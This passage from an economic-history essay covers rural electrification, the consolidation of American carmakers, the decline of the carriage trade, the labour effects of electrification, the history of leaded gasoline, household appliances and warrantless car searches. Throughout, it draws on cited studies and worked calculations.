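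Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, which could reject new share issues and unfair contracts between related companies. The act's best-known clause, which opponents called the "death sentence", generally limited each holding company to one connected system and abolished the upper layers of the pyramids. A companion law gave the Federal Power Commission authority over wholesale electricity sales between states. The industry challenged the holding company act in court and lost, and regulators spent more than a decade breaking up the groups. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

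The act left regional monopolies in place but restricted the holding companies that owned them. A holding company could still own neighbouring utilities that gained from sharing their power stations, but it could seldom keep distant utilities with no wires between them.

### Why private companies left out the farms

Cheap regional power did little for most farmers. A trade magazine explained in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three, on average, in the country. At $2,000 a mile, a rural line cost $667 per customer, while a city line at the same price would have cost $10 to $40 per customer. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) describes an industry trial in which lines to 359 families lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

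Companies also assumed that farmers would use little electricity. An experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, from 1923 to 1928 cast doubt on this. The eight farms that took part used 50 per cent more than the organisers had predicted, and their total use was fairly steady through the year. But they had free use of the appliances and machines, which most farmers would have had to buy.

### Lending to cooperatives

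Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration by executive order in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent the next year, according to *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* in Technology's Stories. The agency expected to lend to private companies, but many of them thought its limits on rates would make rural lines unprofitable. About 90 per cent of the money went instead to cooperatives, non-profit companies owned by their customers.

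*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how farmers got the loans. They formed a cooperative, mapped the route, obtained permission to cross people's land and negotiated a wholesale price for power. The agency rejected projects that could not repay the loan because their power would cost too much. It lent approved projects the money for 25 years at about 3 per cent, checked their engineering and trained their managers. Many farmers distrusted cooperatives because cooperative dairies had failed in the 1920s. Power companies also sent people to meetings to raise doubts about the risk, although a member risked only a $5 fee.

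The agency's lawyers wrote a model law for setting up electric cooperatives, which 23 states had passed by 1940. The law exempted cooperatives from state rate commissions, on the grounds that customers who owned the company would regulate it themselves. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles and simplified the fittings, which cut the cost of a line from $2,000 to $850 a mile.

A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers. Repayments came to $1,091 a month, or $1.36 per customer. At the 5 per cent interest that farmers paid on mortgages, each customer's share would have been $1.68. If the lines had cost $2,000 a mile, it would have been about $2.96 at the project's lower rate. By this rough calculation, cheaper construction saved customers about five times as much as cheaper credit.

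By 1940 the loans had brought power to more than 956,000 farms, which more than doubled the number with electricity. By the end of 1942 only 0.7 per cent of borrowers were behind on principal repayments. The private companies had been too pessimistic about rural demand, but the agency also chose its projects carefully. It favoured places near existing lines, where power was cheaper to deliver, so its repayment record does not show that the most remote farms could have covered the cost of supplying them.

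### What electricity changed in farm counties

Kitchens and Fishback studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people. They compared changes over the 1930s with the amount each county had borrowed per farm, allowing for its earlier condition, other federal spending and its distance from the grid. In simplified form:

change in log(output) = constant + b × loans per farm + other factors

For total farm output they estimated *b* at 0.0004. The average loan in counties that borrowed was $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars, which gives:

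0.0004 × 77 = 0.031, or about 3 per cent more output

Farm output fell in most of these counties during the Depression, so the loans mainly made the fall smaller. They also supported land values and slightly reduced infant deaths, but had little effect on manufacturing or population. Counties with energetic farmers might have borrowed more and also done better even without the loans. Kitchens and Fishback therefore tested whether the later loans were correlated with changes in the 1920s, before the agency existed. They did not find a correlation, which makes this explanation less likely, although the 1920s data covered only some of the outcomes.

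Lewis and Severnini followed 2,162 rural counties and measured how far each was from the nearest large power station as new ones opened between 1930 and 1960. Companies chose the sites mainly for their water, fuel and access to city customers, so whether a farming county ended up near one was partly a matter of chance. Counties where a new station opened closer by kept more of their farm population and had higher land and house prices, but local incomes hardly changed.

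From the rise in land values, Lewis and Severnini estimate that a typical farm household would have given up 24 per cent of its annual income for electricity. They attribute about 60 per cent of the benefit to better living conditions at home, such as running water and washing machines, which farm output does not capture. The 24 per cent figure is much less certain than the rise in land values. The change in distance that raised farmland values by 0.45 per cent raised the share of farms with electricity by only 0.34 percentage points. Scaling this up to a move from no electrified farms to all of them gives:

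0.45 ÷ 0.34 = 1.32, or a 132 per cent rise in land values

That extrapolates very far from small differences. Anything else about a nearby power station that made land more attractive would also inflate the result.

Counties that got electricity early kept an advantage even after others had it too. By 2000, counties that gained a nearby power station in the 1930s had 15 per cent more people than similar counties that waited until the 1940s or 1950s. Near cities, the early counties became suburbs and lost farmland, while in remote areas farming did better. Some of this growth probably came at the expense of the counties that waited, so the population difference does not measure a gain to the country as a whole.

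American farmers could also borrow for wiring and appliances through federal programmes in the 1930s. Lewis and Severnini suggest that a lack of such credit may help explain why electrification has brought smaller gains in poor countries today. In rural Rwanda, Masselus (2024) followed 41 communities for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half the households had still not connected, and connected households used little electricity and did not increase their use over time.

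## What happened to firms and workers

Unlike electricity companies, carmakers had no protected territories. Hundreds of firms entered the industry, but within a generation three of them made most of the country's cars.

### From 272 carmakers to nine

In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, Klepper (2001) traced 725 firms that began making cars for sale in the United States between 1895 and 1966. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 firms started. The number in business reached 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941, even though far more Americans were buying cars. Ford and General Motors made 38 per cent of the industry's output in 1911 and more than 60 per cent in the 1920s. After 1930, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler together made over 80 per cent.

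Klepper's explanation is that a better way of making cars is worth more to a firm that makes more of them. Suppose that a new method costs $100,000 to develop and saves $10 per car. A firm that makes 50,000 cars a year gains $400,000 in the first year, while a firm that makes 5,000 loses $50,000. If rivals can copy the method after a year, the small firm never recovers the full $100,000.

In simplified form, a firm's average cost in Klepper's model is:

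average cost = industry-wide cost − (skill × gains from research) + bad luck

"Research" includes all spending on better products and methods. Large firms do more of it, earn more per car and expand faster. Small firms cannot easily catch up because rapid growth is expensive. As total output rises, car prices fall until new firms can no longer enter at a profit and the weakest existing firms close.

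If this is right, firms that entered early should have kept their advantage as they aged. Klepper found that early and late entrants left the industry at similar rates for about seven years, but after that the early entrants lasted much longer. At age 15, firms that had entered by 1904 were 76 per cent less likely to leave in a given year than firms of the same age that had entered after 1909. At age 25, they were 90 per cent less likely.

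A single invention would probably not have produced this pattern, because its effects should have faded once the surviving firms had adopted it. The number of firms also began to fall before Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. But survival rates are only indirect evidence about research. Klepper and Kenneth Simons had found stronger evidence in earlier work, which showed that early entrants led in innovation, especially in production methods, and that innovators lasted longer.

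Experience in the car industry also helped new firms. Former employees or founders of car companies started 145 of the firms, which Klepper calls spinoffs. Only 15 per cent of all entrants were in the Detroit area, but by 1915 the area produced 13 of the 15 leading makes. Klepper traces most of this success to Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick, whose former employees started companies nearby. Newcomers without experience in the industry did no better in Detroit than elsewhere, so the location probably gave them little advantage. *Scaling Production* dates Detroit's lead to as early as 1903 and credits several local firms that learned how to manufacture cars by experimenting. The accounts are compatible, since employees who left to start their own firms could take those methods with them.

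### How Ford cut the price

Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to $360 in 1916. More than half of that cut came before the moving assembly line. The price was already down to $550 in 1913, when Ford's engineers began experimenting with pulling each chassis past a row of workers.

The earlier savings came largely from making a single model in large numbers. The parts were so nearly identical that workers did not have to file them to fit. Ford could also buy machines that did only one job, such as drilling many holes in an engine block at once. These machines were worth buying only if output was large. For example, $1 million of special equipment would add $50 to the cost of each car if Ford made 20,000 cars, but only $2 if it made 500,000.

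The moving assembly line cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from about twelve and a half hours in 1913 to about an hour and a half by the spring of 1914. Workers disliked the repetitive jobs, and in 1913 Ford had to hire several people to keep each position filled. In January 1914 it offered eligible workers $5 a day, about twice the previous basic pay, and far fewer left. Ford kept cutting the price of its cars after the raise because output per worker had risen so much.

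### Dealers and credit

Carmakers sold mainly through independent dealers, who repaired cars, stocked spare parts and took old cars in part payment. Families that could not afford a new car could buy one of these instead. Dealers also helped to finance the factories, because they usually paid for cars on delivery, before customers had bought them. In the slump of 1920–21, Ford shipped its dealers cars they had not ordered, and many dealers had to borrow from local banks to pay for them.

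Even a cheap car cost more than most families had in savings. General Motors set up its own finance company in 1919 to lend to dealers and customers. A buyer of a $600 car might pay a third at once and the rest over a year:

($600 − $200) ÷ 12 = $33 a month, plus interest

By the mid-1920s most buyers of new cars paid in instalments. Henry Ford disliked consumer debt, and in 1923 his company offered a plan under which customers saved up before they received the car. The company set up a finance arm only in 1928, after General Motors had overtaken it. Credit probably made it harder for small manufacturers to survive, because lenders and buyers had reason to avoid a make that might soon have no dealers or spare parts.

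### Did carriage makers fail to see the car coming?

In a popular version of this history, carriage makers dismissed the car until it ruined them. In *Blind to Disruption*, a warning to executives about AI, Blank writes that of more than 4,000 carriage and wagon companies in the United States, only Studebaker switched to making cars.

Blank gives no source for the 4,000. The nearest official figure is in the Census Bureau's *The Carriage and Wagon Industry*, which counted 4,870 establishments that mainly built complete vehicles in 1909 and 622 that mainly made parts. Other counts use different definitions. *Carriages And Wagons*, by Hopkins and Bond, gives 7,632 establishments for 1900 and includes custom work and repairs in the value of their products. The history blog Wheels That Won the West cites Clement Studebaker, president of the Studebaker wagon company, who estimated in 1887 that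 there were at least 80,000 vehicle makers.

An estimate of 4,000 makers of complete vehicles is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but few of them had a board that could have planned a new strategy. In 1909 more than 60 per cent of establishments in the carriage trade had five or fewer wage earners, and only 25 establishments had more than 250.

More than one carriage company switched to cars, contrary to the claim that only one did. The Census Bureau reported that many carriage and wagon establishments had "turned wholly or in part" to cars, and it had reclassified them as part of the car industry. McFarlan, a carriage maker in Connersville, Indiana, built luxury cars until 1928. The carriage town of Amesbury, Massachusetts, made car bodies from about 1900 to 1930 (Harrold, 2022, *An Introduction to Industrial Amesbury*). William Durant, who founded General Motors, had made his fortune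 in carriages.

Klepper found 120 firms that moved into cars from other businesses, and another 108 carmakers founded by people who had headed such firms. He treats carriages, bicycles and engines as the most closely related trades. His estimates imply that firms that moved into cars from these trades were about 56 per cent less likely to leave the industry in a given year than inexperienced firms that entered at the same time. He does not report the three trades separately, so the figure for carriage makers alone could be higher or lower.

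Studebaker's money and reputation let it buy experience that a village wagon shop could not have afforded. It was already making a wagon every six minutes in 1880, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Thomas Kinney's history *The Carriage Trade*. It began selling electric cars in 1902 and gasoline cars in 1904, at first buying the engine and chassis from outside. It became a leading carmaker by marketing the cars of E-M-F, a Detroit company that former Ford and Cadillac employees had helped to found, and then buying the company. Studebaker made cars until 1966.

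Bicycle makers had more reason to change early, because their market collapsed in the late 1890s. They already worked with steel tubing, ball bearings and air-filled tyres. Alexander Winton, a bicycle maker in Cleveland, was selling cars by 1898. Thomas Jeffery sold his bicycle business and used the proceeds to make the Rambler car. Charles Nash later bought Jeffery's car company and renamed it Nash Motors. Albert Pope, the most famous American bicycle manufacturer, also went into cars, but his company failed.

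Carriage makers were still doing good business in those years. The table uses data from the Census Bureau's *Carriages and Wagons and Materials* (1922) and includes parts makers.

| Year | Establishments | Wage earners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | 6,792 | 73,812 |
| 1904 | 5,588 | 77,882 |
| 1909 | 5,492 | 69,928 |
| 1914 | 5,057 | 52,391 |
| 1919 | 2,544 | 24,682 |

Employment was higher in 1904 than in 1899 and fell most steeply after 1914. In 1919, nearly half of the remaining establishments did only repairs. Clark's *Carriage Making* puts output at 1.7 million horse-drawn vehicles around 1909 and fewer than 50,000 in 1939.

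A carriage maker who correctly predicted in 1909 that the car would succeed would not necessarily have gained by making cars. The car industry was at its most crowded that year, and firms that entered later had the worst record. An owner with a paid-off workshop might have earned more by building wagons for another ten years and then closing. Some carriage makers surely did underestimate the car, but a firm's closure does not show that its owner did.

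Established firms do not always lose to new ones. Klepper (2002), in *The capabilities of new firms and the evolution of the US automobile*, notes that firms entering from other industries usually do better than new firms, and seeks to explain why new carmakers succeeded. In American television manufacturing, by contrast, radio makers came to dominate.

### Horses kept hauling freight

Blank writes that the number of American horses fell from 21 million in 1900 to 10 million in 1930. But farmers kept adding horses and mules until about 1918, when they had more than 26 million, and then replaced most of them with tractors and trucks over the following decades.

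In the cities, the trades that carried passengers declined first. The number of livery stable keepers, who rented out horses and carriages, fell from about 35,000 in 1910 to about 11,000 in 1920, according to federal census counts. But the number of draymen and teamsters, who mostly hauled goods, stayed at just over 400,000.

Horses suited short delivery rounds. A milkman could walk to a doorstep while the horse went on to the next house, and a truck's speed saved little time when it had to stop every few yards. Early trucks were also expensive and unreliable. Trucks took over most city haulage in the 1920s, but horses still pulled some milk and ice wagons in the 1940s.

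A teamster therefore had more time to adjust than a stable keeper. Many teamsters already knew the routes and customers and could learn to drive a truck. Blacksmiths could repair cars or farm machinery. But towns with fewer horses needed fewer harness makers, and carmakers needed leatherworking skills mainly for upholstery.

### Skills in electrified factories

Electrification changed both the number of factory jobs and the work they involved. In *Taking technology to task*, Gray (2013) studied American manufacturing between 1880 and 1940 using a new dataset on the tasks performed in each occupation. Describing jobs by their tasks measures skill more precisely than dividing workers into skilled and unskilled.

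Gray found that electrification "hollowed out" the range of skills. Demand rose for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones, while relative demand fell for the jobs in the middle, which needed dexterity. A factory could need fewer skilled hand workers while hiring clerks and labourers. The results come from ordinary regressions, which cannot fully separate electrification from other changes, such as the growth of large companies with more office work.

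The results look different when farming is included. Gaggl and Gray attribute about half of the national increase in machine operatives between 1910 and 1940, and 18 per cent of the decline in farmers, to electrification. A farm labourer's son who became a machine operative moved up into the middle of the national workforce, even if the machine had replaced a craftsman.

Damron found that electrification raised average wages in North Carolina factories but widened the gap between skilled and unskilled pay and reduced labour's share of income. Labour's share can fall even when wages rise. For example, if a factory's income after paying for materials rises from $100,000 to $130,000 and its wage bill rises from $60,000 to $70,000, the workers' share falls from 60 to 54 per cent.

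### Strikes along a Swedish power line

In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) tested whether workers in early twentieth-century Sweden, where strikes were unusually common, went on strike against electric machines that threatened their jobs.

Factories that already had strong unions might have adopted electricity first, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Molinder and colleagues therefore used a line that the Swedish state built to connect two large hydroelectric stations, Olidan and Älvkarleby. Parishes between the stations got power largely because of their location. In 1900, these parishes had about as many workers and strikes as other parishes.

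The study covers 2,470 parishes, 192 of them along the line. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(1 + strikes) = b × connection to the line + parish effect + period effect + other factors

The parish effect controls for lasting differences between places, and the period effect controls for changes that affected the whole country. Molinder and colleagues estimate that strikes increased by about 11 per cent after a parish was connected. In a simpler test, connection raised the chance that a parish had any strike in a four-year period by about 8 percentage points.

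Most of the increase came from strikes for higher wages, which rose by almost 10 per cent, while strikes against layoffs or wage cuts rose by about 3 per cent. In the Swedish records, Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes that might have been attempts to block new technology. Strikes increased mainly in parishes that already had a lot of industry, and the researchers found no significant effect among farm workers.

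They conclude that electrification strengthened workers' bargaining position. Employers in growing industries needed more labour, and stoppages cost firms more when they had bought expensive machinery. Farm labourers had less power to resist, because a three-horsepower motor for threshing and similar work cost less than an unskilled worker's annual wage. Workers who were easy to replace may have had little hope of winning a strike, so the scarcity of strikes against machines does not show that nobody lost a job to them.

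### Did the displaced workers recover?

Total employment can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not. In the connected Swedish parishes, the workforce grew by about 11 per cent, farming's share of the population fell by 2.3 percentage points, and the share of employment in medium-skilled jobs rose by about 1.5 points. This is good evidence against mass unemployment there. But these are parish totals, which would be the same whether a farm labourer became a mechanic or moved away and was replaced by a mechanic from elsewhere.

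The American carriage trade lost about 45,000 wage earners between 1909 and 1919, while the number in factories making cars, bodies and parts rose from about 76,000 to about 343,000. There were enough new jobs in total, but they were often in other towns, and employers may have preferred younger workers.

Some carriage workers kept their jobs but were counted in a different industry. If a carriage factory switched to making car bodies, the Census Bureau reclassified it, though a painter or upholsterer there could have kept doing the same work. This may help explain why the number of wage earners in Michigan's carriage trade fell by 91 per cent between 1909 and 1919, compared with 29 per cent in Kentucky. Michigan workers also had far more car factories nearby.

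Researchers have to follow the same people over time to learn what happened to displaced workers. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross tracked American telephone operators, mostly young women, whose work telephone companies began to automate in the 1920s. After a city changed to automatic switching, later generations of young women were about as likely to have jobs as before, because other work, such as secretarial jobs, grew. But the former operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

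## Side effects: what was known, when, and by whom

Telephone companies knew that automatic switching would replace operators. People often describe other effects of electricity and the car as things nobody could have known about. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody expected. His essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, lists five causes:

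- ignorance, including cases where finding out seems to cost more than the decision is worth
- error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again
- "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want one result so much that they ignore what else may follow
- basic values, when people feel bound to act whatever the consequences
- predictions that change behaviour and so prevent themselves from coming true

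Merton's example of a self-defeating prediction is Marx's claim that workers would grow poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so helped to keep it from coming true. He also pointed out that unexpected results are not always bad.

The list explains why the people who make a decision may not expect its results, but it is less helpful when somebody else did expect them. For each harm, we can ask whether someone foresaw it and lost the argument, whether a study could have found it but nobody did one, or whether it arose only from mass use. People foresaw crashes, since states set speed limits when few Americans had cars. Smog and the traffic that filled new highways arose from mass use. Smog forms when sunlight acts on the exhaust of many cars. Leaded gasoline is harder to classify in this way.

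### What lead did in the engine

A gasoline engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. The harder the squeeze, the more work the engine gets from the same fuel. For an idealised engine:

efficiency = 1 − 1 ÷ r^0.4

Here *r* is the compression ratio, the volume of the mixture before compression divided by its volume afterwards. Raising *r* from 4 to 6 raises the efficiency from 43 to 51 per cent, so each gallon does about a fifth more work. Real engines were far less efficient. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, estimated in 1925 that cars used only about 5 per cent of the energy in their gasoline.

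Engineers could not simply raise the compression, because the engine would "knock". Part of the mixture exploded by itself before the flame reached it, which made a hammering noise and could damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, stopped the knock. Three cubic centimetres were enough for a gallon. Kovarik (2005) explains in *Ethyl* that other additives also worked, but a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead would treat a gallon, and Midgley expected to make three cents a gallon on a fifth of the market. The company named the product "Ethyl", omitting the word "lead". The lead came out in the exhaust, much of it as fine dust.

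### Warnings before the first sale

Physicians had known for centuries that lead poisoned printers, painters and smelters. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, had arranged a study at Harvard with money from lead manufacturers. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, the study found that lead built up in the bones and left the body slowly.

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He predicted that lead dust would hang near the ground in busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry for the data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then wrote to the chairman of DuPont, which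 was to make the lead additive. Midgley replied that nobody had taken any experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. Merton's first cause fits the division director, who thought a year's work was too much trouble, better than it fits Midgley. Several scientists had written to Midgley or Kettering about the danger, and one called tetraethyl lead "a creeping and malicious poison".

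### The refinery deaths of 1924

In late October 1924, men making the concentrated additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of 49 workers, five died and 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". At DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, workers called the lead building the House of the Butterflies, because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there.

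Counts of the dead vary. By May 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had seen totals of 11 to 15 for all the plants, while Kovarik's figures for three sites add up to at least 19. Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning about a year before he blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters.

After five refinery workers died, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline. But the deaths did not show that exhaust endangered the public, because the workers had handled the concentrated lead additive and drivers bought it diluted to one part in 1,300. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Its researchers had exposed animals to exhaust, but critics objected that the researchers had ventilated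 the cages well and kept lead dust from accumulating.

General Motors had paid for the work. Its first contract with the bureau, in 1923, left the researchers fairly free to publish their conclusions. In 1924 the company gained the right to comment on manuscripts, and later that year the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, gained the right to approve them. Henderson had refused to study the additive for General Motors without more independence. In February 1925, after New York's Public Health Council had in effect approved sales, Henderson (1925) wrote that it was "imperative" to appoint a commission of inquiry.

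### One day in Washington

Ethyl suspended sales shortly before Cumming held a conference on 20 May 1925. The conference lasted less than eight hours, including lunch, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Cumming began by explaining that no federal law let his service control the additive, even if it proved harmful. Henderson replied that the government would have had this power if gasoline were a food.

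Henderson estimated how much lead people might breathe in a busy street. From his earlier work on exhaust, he knew that street air contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and he calculated that leaded exhaust would carry about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of that gas. A man who breathed 4,000 litres of air in ten hours would take in 0.4 litres of carbon monoxide, and with it:

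0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 milligrams of lead

The toxicologist Rudolf Kobert had estimated that 1 milligram of lead a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson acknowledged that actual exposure would be lower if some of the lead stuck in the muffler. But printers and painters already carried lead in their bodies, and he feared that a little more would make many of them ill.

Joseph Aub of Harvard considered the whole country. If all 15 billion gallons of gasoline that Americans burned in a year contained the additive, he calculated, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead. The sum is easy to check, since three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead contain about 3.2 grams of lead:

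15 billion × 3.2 grams = 48,000 tonnes, or about 53,000 American tons

Hamilton doubted that anyone could make this safe. An employer could control conditions in a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find something else, and pointed out that Britain had replaced a poisonous aircraft varnish in the middle of the First World War after only 12 deaths.

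The companies and their supporters also had evidence. Health officers in Ohio had questioned filling-station workers and found no illness from leaded gasoline. A naval officer had flown for ten hours with the exhaust in his face and felt no bad effects. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that could make a gallon go perhaps 50 per cent further when people feared that oil would run out. Henderson answered that few ordinary doctors would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead, so a lack of reported cases proved little.

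Robert Kehoe, the companies' medical adviser, had accidentally shown in an experiment how easily lead spreads. He had put leaded gasoline on some guinea pigs and left others untreated, but the untreated animals absorbed about as much lead. Kehoe blamed dust from cans of the additive that the company had stored in the same room. He argued that nobody would encounter such conditions in the street, because the cans had held the concentrated liquid.

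Much of the dispute was over whether leaded gasoline had to be proven harmful or proven safe. Kehoe promised that Ethyl would stop selling it as soon as anyone showed "an actual hazard". Aub wanted proof that it was not poisonous before sales resumed. When there is little evidence either way, Kehoe's rule keeps a product on sale and Aub's keeps it off. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that Kehoe's rule prevented controls on lead in the environment for nearly four decades.

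The companies also said that they had no alternative. Midgley had told chemists in April that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would prevent knock, although his own laboratory had found others. Kettering told the conference that alcohols allowed high compression without knock. But alcohol would have had to make up a sizeable share of the fuel, and lead was much cheaper.

### Seven months, then forty years

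The conference endorsed the pause in sales and asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts. The committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory hands in Ohio, some of whom had used leaded gasoline for about two years. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how people handled the fuel. Sales resumed that year.

The committee knew that its short study had limits. It warned that wider use might create new conditions, and that small stores of lead in the body might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It urged Congress to pay for continued research. Rosner and Markowitz report that the government never funded this research, and that Ethyl and scientists it employed carried out the later studies.

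Kehoe did most of that work. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped his laboratory, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research. Kehoe boasted that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Industry funding does not make a measurement wrong, but because one laboratory dominated the subject, few people could check its assumptions. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, over five times Aub's estimate.

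Kehoe had found lead in people with no known exposure to it, and he took this to mean that some lead was normal and that the body could cope with it. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, challenged this in 1965. Lead from the air and from equipment had contaminated his samples so badly that he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels with natural ones, because everyone Kehoe tested lived in a polluted world. He estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. He and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's ice had risen steeply since about 1940.

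Later measurements suggest that even this was too low for children. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre for preindustrial blood lead. In the late 1970s, the average among American children aged three to five was 14.9 for white children and 20.8 for Black children, roughly 900 and 1,300 times the preindustrial estimate.

Lead was removed from gasoline only partly for health reasons. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to their 1975 models to clean the exhaust, and these cars needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins a converter. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce lead to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that some specialists were sceptical because they saw old paint as the main danger to children and feared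 that a campaign against gasoline would take money away from removing the paint. A federal court upheld the order in 1976. The agency cut the permitted amount sharply in 1985–86, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's letter. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

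### Estimating the damage

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many Americans alive in 2015 had grown up with high levels of lead. They started with blood tests of 11,616 children aged one to five from federal surveys between 1976 and 2016. Because no representative tests exist for earlier years, they measured how closely blood lead followed sales of leaded gasoline between 1976 and 1993, then used sales to estimate blood lead back to 1940.

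They divided people into seven groups by blood lead and applied results from earlier studies of lead and intelligence:

IQ points lost = sum over the groups of (typical blood lead × loss per microgram × number of people)

By this method, about 170 million people, 53 per cent of the population, had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the 2015 threshold for concern, as young children. The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

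A loss of six IQ points, which few people would notice, matters more across a population. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70. If everyone lost 5.9 points, that share would rise to about 5.4 per cent.

The margin of error for the 170 million is only 2.8 million either way, at 80 per cent confidence, but it does not cover the main uncertainties. The figures for children born before 1976 depend on the assumption that blood lead followed gasoline sales in the same way before that year as it did afterwards. McFarland and colleagues defend this with evidence from other countries, where blood lead rose and fell with leaded gasoline. They give no margin for the IQ total, which also depends on the earlier studies of intelligence. That total covers lead from every source, including paint, pipes and food, but *Childhood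 Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes all 824 million points to leaded gasoline.

Researchers are still looking for lead's effects in old age. In a conference abstract, Brown and colleagues link high levels of lead in the air between 1960 and 1974 to more memory problems half a century later. This link alone cannot show that lead caused the problems, since polluted places differed from cleaner ones in other ways.

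### Did appliances save women time?

Advertisers promised that electric appliances would free women from housework. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances made the work lighter but did not give women the promised free time. One reason was that standards rose. Suppose a family's weekly wash takes six hours by hand and an hour and a half by machine. If the family now expects clean clothes every day and fills the machine four times a week, the washing still takes six hours.

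Appliances also replaced other people's labour. Servants, laundries and delivery boys had done part of the housework, and husbands and children had carried fuel and water. With a washing machine and a car, a middle-class housewife did the laundry herself and drove to the shops. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

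Vanek's comparison leaves out women who stopped being full-time housewives. They may have stopped because appliances made it easier to take a job. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that housework by all women of prime working age fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another twelve by 2005. Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu built an economic model in which cheaper household technology accounts for roughly half of the rise in married women's employment. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and women's wages and attitudes to their employment were also changing.

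The economic historian Joel Mokyr also replies to Cowan, arguing that women cleaned more partly because they had learned that germs cause disease, so some of the extra work improved health. This makes it harder to call higher standards a harm, though it does not explain why women did nearly all the work. Cowan's claim holds up best for middle-class housewives before the 1960s. The effect also depended on mass use. The first family on a street to buy a washing machine could have kept its old standards and saved the time, but once most families had one, neighbours expected cleaner clothes and the laundry's van stopped coming.

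### Traffic stops and police searches

The car also changed Americans' relationship with the police. In *Policing the Open Road* (2019), the legal historian Sarah Seo argues that respectable citizens had seldom dealt with an officer before they began to drive. Once they were driving, almost everyone broke traffic laws. Towns hired more police and let them choose whom to stop, and the courts had to decide what an officer could do after stopping a driver.

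The Supreme Court gave an early answer in *Carroll v. United States* in March 1925. Federal Prohibition agents had stopped George Carroll and John Kiro on the road from Grand Rapids to Detroit, searched their car without a warrant, and found 68 bottles of spirits behind the upholstery. The Court upheld the search because a car, unlike a house, can be driven away while officers look for a judge. Officers still needed probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the car held illegal goods. Seo traces how judges later gave officers more discretion. In 1996, for example, the Court allowed police to stop a driver for a minor traffic violation even if their aim was to look for drugs.

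One objection is that *Carroll* came from Prohibition, not traffic enforcement. The Court also relied on laws dating back to 1789 that let officials search ships without a warrant, so the argument about mobility was older than the car. But few citizens owned ships, while every town had cars by 1925. Police had also long stopped and searched Black and poor Americans under vagrancy laws and other pretexts. For these Americans the car extended an old practice, so Seo's account of a sudden change fits middle-class white drivers better.

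British police may stop any driver without giving a reason, but they generally need reasonable suspicion to search the car. Mass driving probably made frequent stops unavoidable in both countries, but judges and legislators decided what police could do after stopping a driver.

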